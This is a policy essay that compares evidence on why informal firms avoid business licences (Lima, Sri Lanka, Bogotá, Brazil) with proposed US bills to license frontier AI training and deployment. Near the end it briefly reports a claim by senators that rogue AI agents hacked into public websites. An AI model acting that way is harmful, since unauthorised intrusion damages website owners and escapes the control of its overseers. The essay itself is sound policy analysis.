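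Of the 173 firms that remained unlicensed, about 53 could not have got a licence because they failed to meet the zoning or safety requirements. Their problems included poor electrical connections, ruinous buildings and irregularly divided property. The voucher covered the licence fee but not building work such as a new emergency exit, so these owners still faced most of the cost of entry. Excluding them, about a third of the firms that could qualify took up the offer.

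The remaining 120 or so could apparently have got a licence but did not. Even after the offer, the long and tedious procedure accounted for 21% of the reasons owners gave, and the expense for 14%. Jaramillo suspects that recurring costs mattered more than either. Among the 64 owners with provisional licences, 22% named municipal inspections as a drawback and 14% named taxes.

Owners' earlier statements were a poor guide to what they did. In the first survey, 69% of those without a licence said they would consider getting one if the procedure were simpler, and 47% if it were cheaper. The municipality had already simplified the procedure two years earlier, and most owners still did not get a licence when the price fell. GRADE's summary of *Is there demand for formality among informal firms?* concludes that such statements are unreliable. The IFC also misreports one answer from Jaramillo's survey,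 in which 63% of unlicensed owners saw no advantage in *not* having a licence. The IFC reports that 63% saw no advantage in having one, and argues from this that a licence must cost them more than it is worth.

The IFC's account of the offer shows that the licence was seldom free. The first voucher was worth 40 soles, about $14, and covered between 1% and 14% of the cost. Of 300 firms, 23 used it to get a licence. The researchers then raised the voucher to 80 or 100 soles, which covered 21% to 35% of the cost, and ten more firms applied. Finally, staff helped selected owners collect their documents and went with them to the municipal offices, which brought in another 35. A further 27 firms got a licence without using the voucher, making 95 in all, or 32%. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation of IFC's Business License Simplification Program to Promote Entrepreneurship* likewise puts the incentive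 at only $13 to $40.

The voucher would have covered the full cost in only 39 cases, and 16 of those owners accepted. Most owners who could have had a free licence therefore declined it, but that is only 23 refusals in a group that was not randomly selected. For everyone else, the voucher was only a discount. Personal help produced more licences than both rounds of vouchers together, but staff gave it to the owners who seemed most promising, some of whom might also have responded to a larger voucher.

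### Whether a licence helped the business

The owners who declined may have judged correctly. *El impacto de la licencia municipal en el desempeño de las microempresas* (Alcazar and Jaramillo, 2012) followed the firms for two and a half years and found no effect of a licence on revenue, profits, employment, investment or access to credit. A plain comparison of licensed and unlicensed firms would have been misleading, because ambitious owners may be more likely both to get a licence and to grow. The study therefore used the random offer, which made some firms more likely to get a licence for reasons unrelated to ambition. If licences raised profits, firms that received the offer should on average have earned higher profits than those that did not. An English summary, *The Impact of Formality on Microenterprise Performance* (Jaramillo and Alcazar, 2015), mentions apparent effects on profits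 per worker and the number of workers, but neither held up under a different method.

However, the trial could have missed a fairly large benefit. Only 239 of the 604 firms took part in all four survey rounds. The IFC calculated that two groups of 100 could detect a difference of 10%, but most firms that received the offer never got a licence, which dilutes any effect. If the offer raised the share of licensed firms by 25 percentage points, a licence would have to increase profits by 40% to create a 10% gap between the groups. The results count against the idea that a municipal licence transforms a small business, but they are compatible with a modest gain.

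Independent evaluators at the World Bank reviewed both studies and collected more data for *Impact Evaluation of Business License Simplification in Peru* (2012). They confirmed that the reform had saved applicants time and money, but found that it had not improved their access to finance or helped their businesses grow. They still thought the savings worthwhile because owners spent less time away from their shops.

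### Why thousands applied and most stayed out

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because in both cases most owners remained unlicensed. The fivefold rise in licences started from a very low base. Existing businesses made up three quarters of the increase. That is about 5,000 of the roughly 36,000 that had no licence, so about one in seven responded to the reform in its first year. The offer in the trial persuaded a larger share.

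The reform had also reached the keenest owners first. Someone who thought a licence was worth $150 would not have paid $212 for it but would pay $124. Someone who thought it was worth $50 would not buy it at either price, and an owner who dreaded inspections might refuse even a free one. The municipality issued some 12,600 licences in 2006 and 2007, before the trial began. The IFC suggests that these went to the most enterprising firms, the "gazelles", leaving the "slugs" for the trial. This is only part of the explanation, because the average firm in the trial was 2.6 years old, and many must have opened after the reform. Those owners could have used the quicker, cheaper procedure from the day they opened but had not done so.

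The IFC concludes that strict enforcement may be the only way to bring in the rest, and warns that it could cause social unrest. Neither study tested this, because neither varied how often inspectors visited or how large the fines were.

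## What brought informal firms into the legal economy elsewhere

If paperwork drives businesses outside the law, compliance may collapse beyond a certain number of steps, and anyone drafting a licence would want to know that number. In *The Impact of Business Environment Reforms on New Firm Registration*, Klapper and Love (2010) studied the closely related question of how far a government had to cut the procedures, days or cost of registering a company before registrations rose. Their answer is a percentage, which can't be converted into a maximum number of steps.

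### How large a cut has to be

Klapper and Love used counts of new limited companies in 91 countries from 2004 to 2009 and *Doing Business* figures on the cost, days and procedures required to register. For cuts of different sizes, from 20% to 60%, they compared the change in registrations in countries that had cut at least that much with the change in countries that had not. Cuts in cost or days had no statistically significant effect until they reached 50%. Cutting the cost by at least half added about 0.64 new companies a year for every 1,000 people of working age, and cutting the days by at least half added 0.38, compared with an average of about two new companies. For procedures, cuts of at least 40% had the largest effect, adding 0.52.

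Registrations also rose after cuts of 20% or 30% in procedures, but they had been growing faster in those countries than elsewhere before the reform, so Klapper and Love do not credit the reform with the increase. They suspect that governments make small reforms to support growth already under way. The larger cuts passed the same check, though not convincingly. Registrations in countries that cut procedures by 40% had also been growing faster beforehand, by about as much as in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because only 16 countries had made such a cut, while 38 had cut by 20%. The 40% figure is therefore rough, and smaller cuts may have had effects too small to show up in the data.

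A percentage also means different things in different places. A 40% cut takes one country from 15 procedures to nine and another from five to three. Klapper and Love explain why a threshold appears at all with a simple version of the decision rule. A firm registers if the benefit of being registered, b, exceeds the cost, c. A reform that lowers the cost from c₀ to c₁ changes the firm's decision only if

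c₁ < b < c₀

Suppose that registration is worth about $100 to most firms. Cutting its cost from $300 to $180, a 40% reduction, would bring in hardly anyone, while cutting it from $120 to $90, a reduction of only 25%, could bring in many. The threshold depends on what legal status is worth in each country, so most firms might refuse a four-step procedure in one country and accept a 14-step procedure in another.

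Countries with worse procedures needed larger cuts. Klapper and Love rated each country's starting point on an index that combines procedures, days, cost and the minimum capital a founder must deposit. The index has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.65. They estimate that halving the days added 0.40 + (0.75 × index) companies per 1,000 people, so the effect disappears for a country scoring about half a point below average. They attribute this to the smaller benefits that registration tends to bring firms where it is slow and expensive, for instance because banks there lend little to anyone.

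The data could not have shown a universal limit anyway, because the number of procedures ranged only from one to 18 and the study counts only new limited companies. It leaves out sole traders, such as a seamstress who registers under her own name, and does not distinguish a new business from an informal one that has decided to incorporate. Likewise, the number of steps in a proposed AI licence would be a poor guide to how many developers would comply, unless one also knew what the licence was worth to them and how likely they were to be caught without it.

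Within these limits, the study supports de Soto, because easier registration did produce more legal companies when the change was large enough. A government that reduced only one part of the registration burden had to cut it by 50%, but cuts of 40% were enough if it reduced two parts, and 30% if it reduced three. Two cuts of at least 50% in the same year added 0.82 companies per 1,000 people, against 0.60 when Klapper and Love also counted countries that had spread the cuts over several years. Only 14 countries had made two such cuts in the same year. Governments that do so may also be improving much else for business, and Klapper and Love partly dealt with this by adjusting for changes in property registration, credit, contract enforcement and bankruptcy.

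Studies of single countries point the same way. Klapper and Love cite a reform in Portugal that cut the cost and time of registration by half or more and raised the number of start-ups by about 17%. Most of these were small, low-technology firms, the kind that burdensome rules would have deterred most. Mexico cut the time to register a business from 30 days to two, and registrations among eligible firms rose by 5%. But Galiani, Meléndez and Navajas (2015) point out in *On the Effect of the Costs of Operating Formally* that the Mexican increase came from new businesses, not from informal ones registering. In Lima, by contrast, existing businesses had received about three quarters of the new licences.

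### When registration was free

To learn why existing informal firms stay unregistered, several research teams made offers to randomly chosen firms. *The Demand for, and Consequences of, Formalization among Informal Firms* (de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, 2013) reports an experiment with 520 informal firms around Kandy and Colombo in Sri Lanka. One group got no offer. Another got information about registering and a refund of the small fee. The rest got the information and, if they registered, a payment of 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 rupees (about $88, $175 or $350).

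McKenzie reports the results in *Was de Soto wrong?*, a post on the World Bank research blog Development Impact. Information and free registration had no effect on registration rates. Between 17% and 22% of eligible firms registered when offered the two smaller payments, and 48% did when offered the largest, which was worth about two months' profits to the median firm.

The payments show roughly how much the owners disliked being legal. An owner who turns down free registration but accepts 40,000 rupees to register must expect a net loss from being legal, but one smaller than 40,000 rupees. For about half of the eligible firms, then, this expected loss was no more than two months' profits. Waiving the fee was not enough to offset it, but a moderate rise in the benefits of registration might have persuaded many of these owners to register.

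Some of the others could not easily have registered at any price. According to de Mel and colleagues, the most common reason for not registering was a problem with the ownership of land, a difficulty de Soto would have recognised. Refunding the fee does not help an owner who has no clear title to the premises, so the trial does not show whether these firms would have registered if that obstacle had also been removed.

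The researchers revisited the firms three times, the last time 31 months after the offer. Registration had raised average profits, but almost all of the gain came from a few very successful firms, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. They visited the firms with large changes to check that the gains were real. Two vehicle repairers had become official distributors for a parts manufacturer and no longer had to buy parts from another dealer at a higher price. A sawmill could now put the forest service's stamp on its receipts, which let customers carry wood across municipal boundaries without another permit. Its owner estimated that he had been losing 25% of his sales to mills that had the stamp.

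These firms resemble the entrepreneurs in de Soto's account, whose businesses could grow once they were legal. But such firms were rare. Registered firms were no more likely than others to get credit or government contracts, benefits that advocates of registration usually promise. Results from Bolivia were also mixed. Galiani and colleagues describe a study there that used distance from the registration office to measure entry cost. Firms with two to five employees earned more after registering, while smaller and larger ones earned less.

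Galiani and colleagues ran their own trial in Bogotá while a Colombian law of December 2010 was making it cheaper for small firms to register. The law abolished the fee for first-time registration, exempted new registrants from income and payroll taxes for two years, and halved their first annual renewal fee. The researchers divided 1,927 unlicensed firms at random into three groups. The city's Chamber of Commerce invited one group to a workshop about registration and offered another a personal visit. Its staff also offered both groups help with the forms.

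| Group | Firms | Took part | Had a licence in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offer | 362 | – | 9 (2.5%) |
| Workshop | 1,017 | 136 | 29 (2.9%) |
| Personal visit | 548 | 95 | 44 (8.0%) |

The workshop made no real difference, but the offer of a visit raised the share of licensed firms by 5.5 percentage points. Only 17% of the firms offered a visit had one. If the offer did not influence the rest, accepting a visit raised a firm's chance of being licensed by about 32 points (5.5 divided by 0.17). A year later the difference between the groups had vanished because the newly licensed firms had failed to renew, although they still owed no income or payroll tax and renewal fees started at about $17.

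Galiani and colleagues conclude that the fixed cost of registering is not what keeps firms informal. Their randomized comparison does not quite test this, because the law had made registration free for every group. It measured how much advice and personal help added. The firms that got no offer provide stronger evidence that fees matter little. They too could register for free and pay no income or payroll tax for two years, but only nine out of 362 registered. Some owners may not have known about the licence, since only 48% in the first survey said they did. Others may have been put off by the taxes due in the third year, when the exemption ended.

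In Benin, information and help with registering had a significant effect. An April 2025 review by Ulyssea and colleagues attributes this to the high quality of the staff. When the researchers later gave firms the same information without those staff, it had no effect. This fits the Lima trial, in which personal help produced more licences than vouchers did. A good adviser may reduce the time and worry of applying, barriers that a fee waiver leaves in place. In Bogotá, though, personal help had no lasting effect.

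### Making it cheaper to stay legal

A Brazilian programme for entrepreneurs with at most one employee allows a cleaner comparison of entry costs and recurring costs, because the government first eliminated the cost of registering and later cut the taxes that registered firms paid. Ulyssea and colleagues report that the first stage had no effect on the share of firms that were formal, while the second raised it by around 11%. The increase came from informal firms that registered. The programme did not lead people to start more new businesses or help formal ones survive longer.

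An earlier Brazilian programme had reduced registration costs and taxes together. Galiani and colleagues mention one evaluation that found registration rose by 13 percentage points among retailers but did not rise in other sectors. Another found 7.5% more registered firms but could not determine which part of the programme was responsible. Results from the two-stage programme suggest that the tax cut was responsible. Ulyssea and colleagues nevertheless doubt that such policies are worth the cost, because governments usually give up a lot of revenue for a modest gain in registration.

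A government can also make legal status more valuable, and much of that value may come from a firm's customers. Under a value-added tax, a registered business can deduct the tax its registered suppliers have already paid, but it gets no deduction for purchases from unregistered suppliers, so it has a reason to avoid them. Ulyssea and colleagues cite research from Brazil which found that firms were more likely to be formal if their suppliers and buyers were, and also if enforcement against either was stricter. Hadfield's AI registry would work similarly, but commercial buyers would face penalties instead of losing tax deductions.

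### Sending inspectors

The Lima studies left open whether enforcement would bring in owners who had refused a cheaper licence. De Andrade and colleagues, who surveyed firms in Belo Horizonte, tested this in the surrounding state of Minas Gerais by randomly assigning municipal inspectors to firms. According to Ulyssea and colleagues, one additional visit from an inspector made a firm 21 to 27 percentage points more likely to register. The larger effect in Bogotá, 32 points, applies only to the one firm in six that had agreed to a visit, whereas inspectors can visit a firm without its agreement.

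In the decision rule, a visit raises the chance of detection from remote to nearly certain. Visits did not make neighbouring firms more likely to register, however, so their owners evidently did not conclude that they would be next. To get the same result across a city, an authority would have to visit each informal business.

Inspections also reduced lawful activity in some cases. Ulyssea and colleagues describe a study of nearly half a million random workplace inspections in Mexico, aimed at registered firms that might be employing people off the books. The inspections raised the rate at which firms put such workers on the books by six percentage points. But other informal workers became unemployed, and formal employees left for other firms. A year after the first inspection, inspected firms had 11% fewer formal employees than comparable uninspected firms, and the gap later widened to 15%.

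### Three kinds of informal firm

Free registration and inspections may have such different effects because informal firms stay informal for different reasons. *Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea 2018) sorts Brazil's informal firms into three kinds, each matching a long-standing theory of informality. De Soto's theory is that entry costs keep productive entrepreneurs out of the legal economy. The second theory treats informal firms as parasites that could afford to obey the law but earn more by ignoring it. The third is that people run informal businesses to survive, and that these businesses are too unproductive ever to afford the taxes.

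A survey can't directly reveal which kind each owner is, so Ulyssea inferred the shares from a model. An earlier version, *Firms, Informality and Welfare* (Ulyssea 2013), describes the model. In it, firms differ in productivity. A formal firm pays an entry cost and taxes, though it can hire some workers off the books. An informal firm avoids both but risks punishment, and the risk grows with the number of people it employs. Ulyssea adjusted the model until its simulated firms resembled real Brazilian ones, then removed the entry cost to see what each informal firm would do.

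| Kind of informal firm | Response when entry costs disappear | Share, 2018 | Share, 2013 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive, but unable to get past the entry cost | Registers and does well | 9.3% | 12.3% |
| Able to comply, but earns more by not doing so | Stays informal | 41.9% | 47.8% |
| Too unproductive to comply | Stays informal | 48.8% | 39.9% |

These shares would account for most of the trial results. Abolishing a fee helps only about one informal firm in eleven. Inspections can also push the 41.9% that could afford to comply into registering. But inspectors cannot tell those firms from the 48.8% that could not afford it, which strict enforcement might close. Ulyssea and colleagues offer this reading in their review. The trials independently support their conclusion about entry costs, but their warning about how many firms enforcement would destroy depends much more on the model.

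The exact percentages are uncertain, because the largest group changed between the two versions of the model, from firms that profit from breaking the rules to firms that could not survive by following them. The group that fits de Soto's theory was the smallest in both. *Financial Frictions and Firm Informality* presents a rival model in which the informal sector's productive firms remain there because they cannot borrow, and the severity of credit problems determines how many firms fall into each group. If that model is closer to the truth, better access to loans could bring in firms that would ignore a cheaper licence.

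The shares also reflect conditions in Brazil. Registering a business there took 16 procedures and 120 days in 2010, so entry costs might be expected to hold back more firms than in most countries. Taxes were also heavy, with formal firms commonly paying 29% on top of wages and about 9% of their revenue. A firm too unproductive to comply at those rates might manage at lower ones. The model's shares count firms, most of which have a single worker. If the 9.3% would grow much faster than the others once they were legal, their exclusion hurts the economy more than their share of firms suggests. The shares don't carry over to frontier AI, because a company that can pay for a training run can afford to apply for a licence.

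### Firms that register once they know they will succeed

A firm's reasons for staying informal can also change as it grows. More than a third of Brazilian entrepreneurs in the top tenth by income run unregistered businesses, which is evidence against the idea that informal owners are mostly poor. Each year about 10% of all informal entrepreneurs become formal, compared with 27% of those in the top tenth. Guo and Lagos Mondragon, in *Learning in the Shadows*, explain this with a model in which people do not know at first whether their business is any good. They try it out informally, where they lose little if it fails, and register once they are confident that it will last.

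In Guo and Lagos Mondragon's simulations, halving the entry cost lowered the informal share of entrepreneurs from 73.6% to 70.3%. Owners who had discovered that their businesses were weak still could not afford the taxes, and those who were still finding out preferred to wait. Also exempting young formal firms from social security contributions lowered the share to 60% and cut the average time before an informal business registered from 3.6 years to 2.1. Tax revenue rose by more than 8% because the more productive firms grew faster once they were formal. This contradicts the usual finding that tax cuts for registered firms lose money, though here only young firms got the relief.

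Stricter monitoring reduced the informal share further, to 53%, but the number of entrepreneurs fell by 16% and total output by about 1%. Some people who would have tried out a business informally, including a few who would have been very successful, kept their jobs instead. Enforcement has better results in other models of the Brazilian economy. Guo and Lagos Mondragon acknowledge that it raises output in Ulyssea's work, and the 2025 review describes a model in which stronger enforcement leaves people better off even though unemployment rises. The disagreement is largely about whether unregistered businesses take customers from more productive legal ones or eventually become productive legal businesses themselves.

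Guo and Lagos Mondragon knew the results of Brazil's two-stage programme when they designed their simulations, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Their model is more informative about how easily a researcher can overestimate entry costs by assuming that owners know from the start how good their businesses are. When owners learn this over time, the model matches the number of formal firms in Brazil with an entry cost of about R$4,873 in 2018 money, less than a fifth of what an average worker earns. Without learning, the entry cost has to be 34 times as high to explain why so many firms stay informal. That version also predicts that only 1% of informal entrepreneurs will register each year, while the version with learning predicts 7%, much closer to the real 10%.

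## Proposals to license frontier training runs

An AI developer that needed a licence to train would have to apply before it knew what its model could do, whereas Guo and Lagos Mondragon's entrepreneurs register once they know their business works. Supporters of licensing want a check that early because nobody else would know either. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread quickly to others.

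### From a Senate hearing to a licensing scheme

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. AI as Normal Technology noted that year that OpenAI and others proposed to require licences only above a compute threshold, which would have exempted small developers. In September 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI law that included licences for advanced models.

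Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative. Their paper lists 24 contributors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them necessarily endorsed every claim. It treats licensing as one way to enforce safety standards; the alternative is a supervisor that identifies and punishes developers who break them. The paper suggests licensing deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models, and warns against both overregulation and moving too slowly. It acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model, one that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, is too imprecise to use in a law. In 2025 the policy researcher Haydn Belfield went further on development, proposing that large training runs require government approval in advance.

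Smith gives the fullest account of what an applicant would have to do. In his example of Microsoft and OpenAI, the steps would be:

1. Microsoft gets a licence for the data centre, which has to be a secure facility with secure hardware.
2. OpenAI applies for a licence to develop the model. It agrees to control who can use the model, guard against disloyal staff and protect the model's parameters from theft.
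3. OpenAI trains the model and tests it for dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.
4. OpenAI tests the finished model, fixes the problems it finds, shows that the model behaves safely and applies for a licence to deploy it.
5. After release, OpenAI keeps testing the model, monitors what users ask and what the model answers, and reports new dangers.

The first four steps are part of the entry cost, and the fifth is a recurring cost. A company would need only three licences, compared with eleven permits for the Lima workshop, but step 4 could take a long time. As with a new drug, the company must show that its product is safe before selling it. Drug regulators have long-established trials, but Smith calls tests of AI's national security risks "severely underdeveloped". In Lima, unpublished requirements slowed safety inspections. An AI regulator could publish only the requirements it already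 knew how to test, and an applicant might have to wait while the regulator worked out the rest. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality in a regulator, but he proposes no deadline for its decisions.

### The bills in Congress

Smith considered placing a licensing body in the Department of Energy, the Department of Commerce or a new agency. Three later bills each use a different one of these options. The bills differ much more in whether the government could refuse a developer.

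Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* goes less far than their 2023 framework. Anyone who develops a system using more than 10²⁶ operations (written as FLOP in later sections) would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would have to hand over the system's code, training data and parameters on request. Nobody could deploy such a system outside their own organisation without complying. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no express power to refuse a release. But it doesn't define when a developer has provided enough, so officials could hold up a release by requesting more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The bill provides for that possibility by giving the department 360 days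 to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives, uses the same 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model but adds tiers based on spending and revenue. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years and had revenue above $50 million. Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model, it would have to register with the Department of Commerce by filing a statement and paying a fee. The statement would give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but no information about the model. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

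The licences in the bill are for inspectors. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period, would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The verifier would report on the company's safety measures at least every six months and could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If licensing were slow to start, the developer could keep working without a verifier, whereas a Lima shopkeeper who could not find a licensed architect could not get a licence.

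The government would have to act to stop a model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at any hearing. De Soto's team waited 289 days in Lima, and no official had to justify the delay. Holding a model back that long would take a provisional order, a final order and two renewals.

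The third bill would create a full licensing system. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligence, which *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Development of other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a permitting process in which the department would have complete access to a laboratory's data centres and could adjust the definition of "advanced" over time.

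| | Hawley and Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Join federal testing | File a statement and pay a fee (large developers) | Submit a development plan |
| Before release | Provide any material the department requests | Publish a report on the model | Get approval |
| Power to stop a model | None stated | Emergency orders | Refusal of approval |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | $10,000 a day for not filing; up to $1 million a day for other breaches; up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |

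The FRONTIER Act's penalty for failing to register is small. At $10,000 a day, it comes to $3.65 million a year, about 1% of what a developer at the $1 billion mark spends annually. A court might also apply the general penalty of up to $1 million a day, because the registration duty is in the same part of the bill. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction. Even without these measures, a developer would have little reason to refuse, since the form requires so little information.

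None of these bills is law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a further draft, by Senate negotiators, that would let the government block models. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) covers another proposal, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Democrats won a majority in November, and Wilkins reports that the bill has gained support since, though moderate Democrats may not back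 it.

### Objections and replies

In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a licensing requirement would be infeasible to enforce. A government could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing and then investigate those customers, but as training becomes cheaper, the reports would have to cover ever smaller customers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented cooperation between countries. A reader commenting on the essay goes further, claiming that anyone can build an AI system on a home computer and hide it there. That is believable for a small model, but a frontier run takes thousands of specialised chips, and a government that licensed only those runs would have no reason to search people's homes.

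Their other main objection is that licensing would leave a handful of companies in control of the best models. A security flaw in one model could then expose thousands of apps at once, and a job applicant could be turned down everywhere because every employer used the same screening tool. Those companies would also decide what chatbots may discuss. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the industry's lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Altman's testimony is consistent with that, though a company that sincerely feared its products would have said much the same.

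A licence would add little concentration at the frontier itself, because a start-up that cannot raise a billion dollars is already excluded. The objection is stronger for universities, non-profits and developers of open models, which can come fairly close to the frontier for much less money but could be stopped by a burdensome application. Supporters of licensing acknowledge this danger. Smith warns that overly complex rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies", and an earlier Senate bill on extreme AI risks, available from GovInfo, includes the principle that new requirements should not "bar new entrants". The FRONTIER Act applies that principle through spending tiers, which the Hawley and Blumenthal bill lacks.

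Opponents also argue that heavy rules would send AI work abroad. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation". It also links to a post in which President Trump said that Google planned a massive plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. If Trump is right about Google's reasons, permit rules did move investment abroad, but those permits were for a building. Google would still need a licence to sell Americans a model trained in Finland if the licensing law covered sales. The FRONTIER Act applies to any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, wherever its computers are.

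A foreign rival with few American customers is harder to deal with. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies set rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument against voluntary commitments, but it does not address whether Chinese developers would overtake American ones during the pause. To address that, the sponsors' bill would direct the government to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence "from being developed anywhere in the world", as Sanders's office put it. Until other countries signed, the United States would restrain only the developers it could reach.

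Supporters also point to the risk of waiting for such an agreement. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote in September 2026 that groups of rogue AI agents had hacked into public websites, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". If Scholz is even roughly right, losing some business to foreign competitors would be a small harm by comparison. If the danger is much smaller, the same licence might do more harm than good. The disagreement over licensing is therefore largely about how dangerous the models are, which de Soto's evidence on paperwork cannot settle.

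### What Lima's burden would be for an AI developer

The Lima workshop had one worker, so its entry cost of 32 monthly minimum wages was roughly 32 months of the smallest possible payroll. An AI developer's burden can likewise be measured in months of its ordinary spending.

The table takes the size of the large developers from the FRONTIER Act. A developer that just meets the $1 billion test spends an average of $27.8 million a month, and one that just meets the $10 billion test spends ten times that. The table's other inputs for AI are assumptions. A full licence costs a large developer $10 million in fees, tests and lawyers. A small firm that adapts an open model, which anyone can download, spends $20,000 a month and would pay $100,000 for a simpler licence. Every applicant waits 289 days, or 9.5 months, during which it keeps paying its staff and suppliers and gets nothing in return. No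 bill specifies a wait of that length. For the workshop, the table assumes the owner would otherwise have earned the minimum wage.

| | Monthly spending | Direct cost of the licence | Direct cost in months of spending | Delay in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima workshop | $38.50 | about $865 | 22.5 | 9.5 | 32 |
| Small firm adapting an open model | $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |
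| Developer at the $1 billion mark | $27.8 million | $10 million | 0.4 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Developer at the $10 billion mark | $278 million | $10 million | 0.04 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Without the delay, the licence costs the $1 billion developer about 11 days of spending. To match the workshop's 32 months, the licence would have to cost about $890 million. Delay makes up about 30% of the total burden in Lima, 66% for the small firm and 96% for the $1 billion developer. Cutting the wait by half would therefore nearly halve the large developer's burden, while abolishing the fee would barely reduce it.

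The comparison is rough. The workshop also had to buy cloth and pay rent, so 32 months of wages would equal fewer months of its total spending. A large developer would keep selling its existing models and move its researchers to other work during the 289 days, so 9.5 months is closer to an upper limit. For a developer at the $1 billion mark, that limit is about $264 million.

The licence looks more expensive when compared with the cost of a single training run. If a run costs $50 million, in line with Hadfield's estimate, a $10 million licence adds 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in 2023 that a developer could train a model like Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, for less than $1 million. The same licence would have cost over ten times as much as the computing for that model.

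A delay also makes a developer lose its place in the market, which the table leaves out. OpenAI released its Astra model on September 3, 2026, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it had applied for a deployment licence that day and waited 289 days, Astra would have reached customers on June 19, 2027. If OpenAI finished a better model every six months, the successor would be ready 15 weeks before Astra went on sale, and OpenAI might reasonably abandon Astra's application. A sewing workshop that opened nine months late could still sell the same shirts. If training an AI model required a separate licence with the same wait, the two licences would take 578 days, or about 19 months.

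How much a developer loses also depends on whether its rivals wait. If every company had to wait 289 days, none would fall behind the others, although customers would get better models later. If OpenAI waited 289 days and a competitor waited 30, the difference would largely determine which of them led the market. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to avoid the process when delays are uneven than when they are long but equal, and they also have a reason to bribe or lobby officials for faster approval.

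The initial pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would itself add a delay. The FRONTIER Act gives an existing department 180 days to write its first rules. A new department would presumably need longer, so the pause could approach the 289 days of the Lima test before anyone had submitted a plan.

### Which response each developer would choose

Large developers would probably comply with the FRONTIER Act, because registration costs them almost nothing and the audits would cost little relative to their spending. The Sanders and Casar bill would make other responses more attractive. Hiding a training run seems the least likely of these, even for a company that could conceal a data centre, because thousands of employees would know about it. Some employees have already endorsed the bill publicly, and according to Wilkins, those who took part in a hidden run could be banned from the industry for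 ten years. A licensed company would take a smaller risk by underreporting its computation, since fewer people would need to know.

Developers are more likely to postpone release than to move abroad. As Roll Call describes it, the bill requires final approval before public deployment, so a company with an approved development plan might finish a model and use it internally while it waited. If the model sped up the company's own research, that would offset part of what it lost by waiting. The FRONTIER Act partly covers internal use, since large developers would have to report its risks every three months. Moving abroad makes sense mainly for a company that could prosper without American customers, and few of the current American leaders could. It would be easier for these companies to put new data centres abroad and keep selling at home.

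Small developers would respond differently, and the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would affect them most. It covers anyone who, for commercial use, "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, but it doesn't define the phrase. A three-person firm that adapted a large open model might have to join the federal programme. The Department of Energy could also request training data that the firm had never possessed, because another company had built the original model. The minimum fine of $1 million a day equals 50 months of the small firm's assumed spending, compared with about 26 hours of spending by the $1 billion developer.

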